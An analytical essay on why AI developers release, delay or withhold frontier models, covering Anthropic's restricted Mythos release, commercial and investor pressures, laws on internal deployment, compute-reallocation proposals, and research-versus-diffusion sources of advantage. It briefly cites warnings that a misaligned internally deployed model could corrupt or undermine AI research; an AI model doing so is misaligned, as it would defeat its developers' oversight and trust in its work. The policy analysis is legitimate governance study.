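People who replied to Branwen asked how a model would get feedback on tasks that a computer cannot check, such as summarising a book. A developer with enough chips can also sell a model while training on its output, as the leading developers have mostly done. OpenAI went on to sell o3 and its successors. Branwen was probably right about where much of the value lies, given how much Anthropic spends on research, but competition has so far kept good models on sale.

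### Delayed, restricted and permanently withheld models

In a *delayed release*, the developer uses a model alone for a while and then sells it to anyone, so customers lose time. In a *restricted release*, only organisations that the developer chooses can use the model, which lets the developer influence who gains an advantage over whom. With *permanent withholding*, outsiders never use the model and benefit only from whatever it helps the developer make.

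Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but at first gave access only to a limited set of partners, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The partners used it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said that its safety policy had not required it to restrict the release.

| Date (2026) | Who could use models of this class |
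|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff, who began using an early version |
| April | About 50 organisations in Project Glasswing |
| Early June | About 200 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anyone, through Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic judged no existing safeguards sufficient. The restriction therefore delayed access for most customers, who got a model of the same class 15 weeks after internal use began. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that it cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

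Anthropic continued to restrict access to the most dangerous abilities. Fable 5's safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic released a companion model, Mythos 5, at the same time, but initially only through Glasswing. A security company outside the programme could buy Fable 5 and still be unable to do work that a competitor inside it could. Mythos Preview seems never to have gone on general sale.

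A shortage of chips may also have played some part. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which users had to buy credits, and said it might extend that period if it had the capacity. This suggests that the company was short of chips in June, but it is only weak evidence of why it restricted the earlier model in April.

Outsiders at least knew that Mythos Preview existed. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and described the jump in hacking ability while the model was still unreleased. This gave banks and governments some time to prepare. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had at first kept from the public completely, though he could count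 only models that developers had announced.

A model can also be on sale in one place but not in another. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by four American developers, reports that these developers have sometimes released new models late in Europe or not at all.

### How far ahead internal models usually are

The best-documented delays between building a model and releasing it are from a few years ago. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts GPT-4's period of internal use at six months. OpenAI would have spent some of that time on further training and safety tests, which a developer needs to do even if it wants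 to sell the model as soon as possible.

Redwood Research thinks the gap has since become much shorter, mainly because of stronger competition. Developers now tend to release models soon after finishing them, so their staff learn little about new abilities before everyone else does. The 15-week gap for Mythos-class models was long by this standard, but Anthropic treated that model as exceptional. Some gap remains, since METR's October assessment of Anthropic drew on models the company had not yet released.

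For now, customers can turn to other developers, whose models are usually not far behind. If one developer withholds its best model, its customers therefore lose a few months of progress at most, unless that developer is far ahead or its rivals also withhold their best models. A gap of the same length will matter more if AI speeds up research.

### Why developers keep selling

Anthropic has committed to paying its suppliers for years ahead, while most of its customers can leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had firm contracts for about $10.8 billion of future service. That is less than Anthropic's second-quarter revenue and about 4% of the $276.2 billion minimum it later reported owing Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Nearly all the revenue needed to pay these bills has to come from purchases that customers have not yet committed to.

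If Anthropic had kept its best models to itself in the second quarter and lost half its business to OpenAI and Google as a result, its revenue would have fallen from $11.6 billion to $5.8 billion. It spent $5.6 billion on compute that quarter, so it would have had only $0.2 billion left to pay its staff. Its rivals would also have had more money to rent chips, perhaps including chips that Anthropic wanted.

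Anthropic is trying to reduce this risk by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. Customers that sign give up most of their ability to leave. If Anthropic later kept its best model for internal use, they would have to keep paying for an older one, unless their contracts promised access to new models.

A developer also learns things from selling a model that it would not learn from internal use. Redwood Research gives examples of AI company staff being surprised by what their models could do or how the public reacted, and says ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised everyone. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT internal, it might have taken much longer to learn how many people wanted it.

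### Whether investors could replace customers

Some investors will fund a developer that has no customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which plans to build superintelligence without selling any products first. The company is much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, so its funding does not show that investors would pay for a frontier developer's compute if that developer had no customers.

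A large developer could still operate for a long time without revenue on money it has already raised. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had enough cash and short-term investments to meet its obligations for about 22 months without any revenue, assuming those obligations stayed at the coming year's level and it had no other costs. The real period would be shorter, because Anthropic also has to pay staff and its compute bills are growing. But losing all its customers at once would not stop it within weeks.

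Keeping its best model for internal use would make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money. Investors value the company partly because its revenue rose 14-fold in a year. If the model had no sales, they would have to judge its worth without seeing customers use it. Withholding the model would also make Anthropic more likely to miss the revenue targets attached to Google's funding offer.

Investors would have little formal say over how Anthropic used the model, because the founders' company will hold most of the votes and a trust will choose most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The directors could therefore defend keeping a dangerous model off the market even though Anthropic would earn less.

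The investors' main power would be to refuse new money, which matters little to a developer with a year or two of cash. They also might not object to the developer withholding its best model. Unlike customers, who want that model this year, investors may gladly wait if the developer can use it to build something far more valuable. A developer that relied on investors rather than customers would therefore face less pressure to make its models widely available.

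### What the law requires

*AI Behind Closed Doors* argued in April 2025 that the most advanced AI will operate first inside the company that built it, and that there seemed to be no rules for this. It warned that a model with the wrong goals could corrupt AI research, and that a few people could gain great power unnoticed. Its recommendations include extending companies' safety policies to internal use and sharing selected information with governments.

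Several laws now cover internal use to some extent. The table uses comparisons by METR (2026) and by Kwon and Casper.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use; send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Give the EU's AI Office a general safety framework; report serious incidents |
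| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports due in 72 hours instead of 15 days |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit of procedures |

These laws still require much less information about an internal model than about one on sale. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a model only when it "deploys" the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The summaries about internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules before passing it. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to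 $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent more than $1 million on research computing every half hour in the first half of 2026.

SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but does not define "extensively". The main duties apply only to companies that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer with no sales and no large affiliate would therefore not have to submit the internal-use reports, however powerful its model was.

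In Europe, developers that have signed the code of practice must give the AI Office a detailed report before placing a model on the market. For a model used only internally, the office mainly receives the developer's general framework. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers internal use, because it applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use", but the boundaries are untested. Regulators can also request more information, though they would first need to know there was something to ask about.

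Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how their internal models differ from public ones, how long the models work without human direction and roughly how many employees can use them. They also propose disclosing the share of internal inference that goes to these models. But if a developer published that share, rivals might see it moving compute into automated research and hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted auditors.

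### Proposals to move compute back to customers

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers disclose how they divide all their compute, perhaps every two weeks, so that outsiders can verify an agreement to do less research. A developer would record every job its chips run, including who started it, which model it used and how long it took. It would convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and sort the jobs by purpose. "Capabilities" work would include experiments, training, data generation and any other research that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. An independent auditor would check the results.

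Dean and Larsen illustrate this with two invented disclosures. Without an agreement, 66% of compute goes to capabilities work and 19% to serving customers. The 66% includes 2% that serves customers but produces answers the developer later uses to train its models. With an agreement, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. Everything else, such as safety research, checks for misuse and idle chips, rises from 15% to 29%.

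Lowering the share of a developer's compute that goes to capabilities research from 66% to 20% would cut that research's compute by 70% at first. But if the developer's total compute quadrupled each year, as Anthropic's spending on compute recently has, research compute would return to its original level after about ten months. To keep it down for longer, developers would have to keep lowering the share.

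Developers would also have reasons to cheat. A developer could pay an outside company to generate training data and count the work as customer service, or label capabilities research as safety research. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method could not withstand this kind of cheating, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. They suggest starting with disclosures under SB 53, then moving to financial reports or new laws with heavier penalties for false statements.

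AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes fixed minimums, such as 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results the developer must publish. At most 5% would remain for other research. Another option would bar developers from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. Customers would then usually get a new model before the developer could use it to build the next one.

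A 70% minimum would greatly strengthen deployers. If it had applied to Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026, the company would have had to move about $6 billion from research to serving customers, raising the amount spent on customers from $2.4 billion to about $8.5 billion. It would probably have had to cut prices sharply to find enough buyers. The compute owners would have received the same rent, and rivals not covered by the rule could have used the time to catch up.

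## AI research or use across the economy as the source of advantage

A developer that keeps its best model for internal use is betting that the model is worth more for AI research than for serving customers. It will be right if advantage comes mainly from a *research lead*, in which a few developers use AI to improve AI faster than anyone else can. But advantage may come from *broad use*, in which many businesses, armies and public bodies use AI in their existing work. Broad use would favour deployers and their countries, and developers would be their suppliers, much as generator makers supplied electrified factories.

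### How much growth comes from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the case for broad use in early 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They disagreed with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all described scientific research as one of AI's main benefits.

Erdil and Barnett first argue that research produced only a small share of past growth. American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from giving workers more capital, such as machines and buildings. Private R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year, and they estimate that public R&D added about as much. Together, the two account for roughly 20% of the growth. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

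They then compare the effects of adding labour and adding R&D. In the United States, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, and they put the effect of 1% more R&D at about a fifth of that. The country also spends about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour, so they conclude that AI will create most value by doing ordinary work. A company that pays for research also captures only part of the benefit, which gives it less reason to use AI for research.

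These figures support the conclusion only if AI labour is plentiful. Suppose a country has 100 million ordinary workers and 5 million researchers, and AI workers can do either job. The table uses Erdil and Barnett's elasticities, 0.6 for labour and 0.12 for research, and holds everything else constant.

| AI workers added | Long-run gain in output if all do ordinary work | If all do research |
|---|---|---|
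| 1 million | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 100 million | 52% | 44% |
| 1 billion | About 320% | 89% |

A million AI workers add more in research than in broad use across the economy, because they increase the number of researchers by 20% and the number of ordinary workers by only 1%. Broad use adds more once there are about 73 million AI workers. Erdil and Barnett mention a study whose estimates imply an elasticity of 0.3 for research. They doubt its assumptions, but at 0.3, broad use would not overtake research until the country had 1.8 billion AI workers.

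All these gains go to the economy as a whole. A developer that used its AI workers for general research would have to charge for the results before other companies copied them.

### Whether AI will automate research first

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, and for one of the five most important. The others included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI able to do all 14 tasks could probably do most other jobs too.

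People do AI research almost entirely on computers, so medical science is a poor guide to it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026, when most American businesses were not using AI. Automation has so far gone further in AI research than in the rest of the economy. Erdil and Barnett may still be right about medicine and other fields that require laboratory work.

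AI research also differs from other research in that its product can do more research. A drug company that discovers a better painkiller does not get better chemists. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 on one basic measure fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research has never improved most products that fast, so the modest share of past growth that came from research may be a poor guide to what AI research can do.

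Erdil and Barnett doubted that better software could keep accelerating AI progress without more chips. Software efficiency and experimental compute had both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends on compute. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculated that if researchers and compute are no easier to substitute for each other, the acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient. They admitted that the evidence was poor, and direct estimates of this elasticity for AI research still range from about zero to 2.58.

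They also argued that automating parts of research, such as programming, had brought only marginal gains. That argument is weaker now, since METR's assessment implies that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast by October 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possibility in which AI improves only in "narrow" capabilities. A model might become excellent at making training more efficient without getting much better at running a warehouse or treating a patient. Its developer would then have a large research lead but little to sell, and deployers would notice little change.

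### Anthropic's bet on closing the loop

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop" and that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic used the phrase in June 2026 for a possible stage at which "future versions of Claude could be continuously improved by Claude itself". Anthropic says in the filing that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research", and warns that misaligned models "could undermine that work" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

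The prospectus is good evidence of Anthropic's spending plans, but weak evidence that they will work. A company selling shares has a reason to present an expensive plan as necessary, and its lawyers write the risk section to cover even unlikely losses.

In the video Anthropic showed investors in November, which Willison (2026) transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown calls gains in training efficiency "compute multipliers". With a multiplier of 4, 100 chips do the work of 400. Brown says multipliers build on one another and give Anthropic an advantage that is "hard to replicate". He expects Claude to discover them entirely by itself one day.

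A rival could match a fourfold multiplier by finding the same method or by using four times as many chips. Finding the method may not take long, judging by how soon Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with far less training compute. Multipliers therefore seem easier to replicate than Brown suggests, though a developer could stay ahead if automated research produced new ones faster than the old ones spread.

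Automated research can also give a developer more leverage over compute owners. Brown says that adapting Claude to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. A developer that can change chips within days has a better alternative when it negotiates with Google or Amazon, though it still has to find someone with enough AMD chips to rent.

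Anthropic has also tried to sell its model widely while denying competitors the model's help with AI research. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it included hidden safeguards that made the model less effective at developing frontier AI. Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic walked the policy back. But if the estimate was right, a developer could serve nearly all its customers normally and still withhold the use that matters most to its rivals.

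The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed the opposite rule in the same month. The developer with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Deployers would lose nothing, and others would catch up with the leader.

Anthropic is betting on broad use as well. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, quotes a Reuters report that the company expects AI to change the world economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet. Gruber's view that the share sale makes sense only if Anthropic alone builds a superintelligence seems too strong, because the company already earns a great deal from businesses that use Claude in their own work. Rijo reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter.

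### The diffusion view

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from important technologies by spreading them through many industries, even when a rival led in the newest ones. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses adopted computers more widely. Ding thinks the supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt a technology to a particular business mattered more than a few brilliant inventors.

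Adapting a business to a new technology can take decades. When factories first adopted electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. Owners gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then rearrange the factory around the work.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan apply similar reasoning to AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of AI research has checkable answers, unlike much of the work of running a hospital. A research lead could therefore grow for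 some time before most deployers benefited much.

Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases, none of which involved a technology that could help install itself. AI agents might do much of the work that engineers did in those cases, such as connecting a new system to a company's old databases. Some delays would remain, because managers would still have to reorganise jobs and regulators would still have to approve new procedures. Cunningham and colleagues note that even in research, employers might keep people in jobs that AI could do just as well for the same money.

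The theory also explains national advantage better than it explains the leverage of individual deployers. If every hospital in a country adopts the same AI, the country gets cheaper care, but no hospital gains an advantage over the others.

### How much organisations use AI

In late 2026, AI use in the United States was widespread but mostly light. Census Bureau figures reported in December in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* showed that a quarter of businesses used AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

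AI use was far heavier inside the AI developers. In an OpenAI chart that Willison reproduced, the median researcher's use of coding agents was about $600 a day in late August, up from roughly $150 in July. At the late-August rate, 250 working days of use would cost $150,000 per researcher.

A deployer that has seen no effect from AI on its profits could stop using it and lose little. The developer therefore has little leverage over the deployer, but the deployer has gained no advantage from AI either. As a deployer reorganises its work around a model, it earns more from the model but would also lose more without it, which gives the developer more leverage.

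Deployers as a group already matter a great deal to developers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on research computing and infrastructure for every dollar its customers paid. According to the survey figures, three-quarters of American businesses do not use AI. If they began to, developers would have much more money for research.

### What deployers have that developers lack

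A model usually needs other things before it can earn money or change anything in the physical world. In 1986, the economist David Teece called such things *complementary assets*. One of his examples was the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s but soon lost the market to competitors such as General Electric, which already sold equipment to hospitals and had staff to service it.

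| What a deployer may hold | Example | How a developer could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | A bank's records of which borrowers failed to repay | Buy access, or lend money and wait |
| Physical assets | Operating theatres, factories, aircraft | Buy or build them, often over several years |
| Licences | Permission to run a hospital or an airline | Apply, or buy a company that has one |
| Customers | Patients whose insurer sends them to a particular hospital | Win them gradually, or buy the business |
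| Legal authority | A government's power to tax, arrest or wage war | It cannot buy this |

Money can buy most of these assets, so they protect a deployer less when the developer is very rich. Legal authority is an exception, and the dispute between Anthropic and the American government shows how a deployer can use it. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War also designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

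An ordinary customer could have cancelled its contract, but it could not have given Anthropic an official designation that might deter other buyers. Anthropic warns investors that customers may delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. In August, a district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had retaliated unlawfully. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

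The government had leverage, but by late October it had not been decisive. Anthropic was still fighting the designation, and its revenue had kept growing. Nationalisation, which Nolan lists among the political risks, would be a far stronger use of the same authority.

### A hospital group under each source of advantage

Suppose a hospital group could save $180 million a year by using AI to write medical notes, prepare bills and schedule operations. Two developers sell equally good models, and the group needs only one. If the three split the savings by Shapley value, as in the earlier bargaining example, the group gets $120 million and each developer gets $30 million. The group might need two years to connect its records and retrain its staff. It then has an advantage over other hospitals until they have done the same.

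Now suppose one developer has a lead of several years, and its AI can design treatments worth $900 million a year. It still needs patients, doctors and licensed buildings to test and deliver them. If either of two hospital groups could provide these, the developer gets $600 million and each group gets $150 million. Each group earns more than in the first case but has less leverage, because the developer can threaten to work with the other. If only one group is suitable, it gets half, or $450 million.

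The hospital's assets also limit how quickly the developer can use its lead. The AI might design a cancer drug in a day, but a trial measuring two-year survival takes at least two years. By then, rivals may have an equally good model. The developer could buy the hospital group to avoid sharing the profit, but the trial would take just as long and the authorities might block the purchase.

A manufacturer would be in a similar position if the AI designed a better engine. The manufacturer would have more leverage if nobody else had a factory that could build the engine, and less if the developer could take the design to several competitors.

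### How research and broad use support each other

Developers fund much of their research with revenue from broad use, and they need good research to keep that revenue. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to weaker models, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. A developer that falls behind in research can lose some of the income it needs to catch up.

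Broad use of AI could also remove shortages of compute and data that would otherwise stop the software feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that higher output across the economy pays for more of both.

Chip production may be the most important link between AI research and the use of AI across the economy. As Epoch AI explains, if research runs short of compute for experiments, further acceleration depends on making more chips. AI can speed up chip production only if companies use it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply that chain. A developer with a research lead would then need chipmakers, equipment suppliers and construction companies to use AI well.

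For example, suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute. One automates its research, which makes its compute four times as effective, but then runs out of useful experiments and stays at the equivalent of 400 units. The other gets no such gain but doubles its chips every year because its suppliers use AI to build faster. It catches up after two years and has twice as much effective compute as the first after three. If it has also learned the first developer's methods by then, it has eight times as much.
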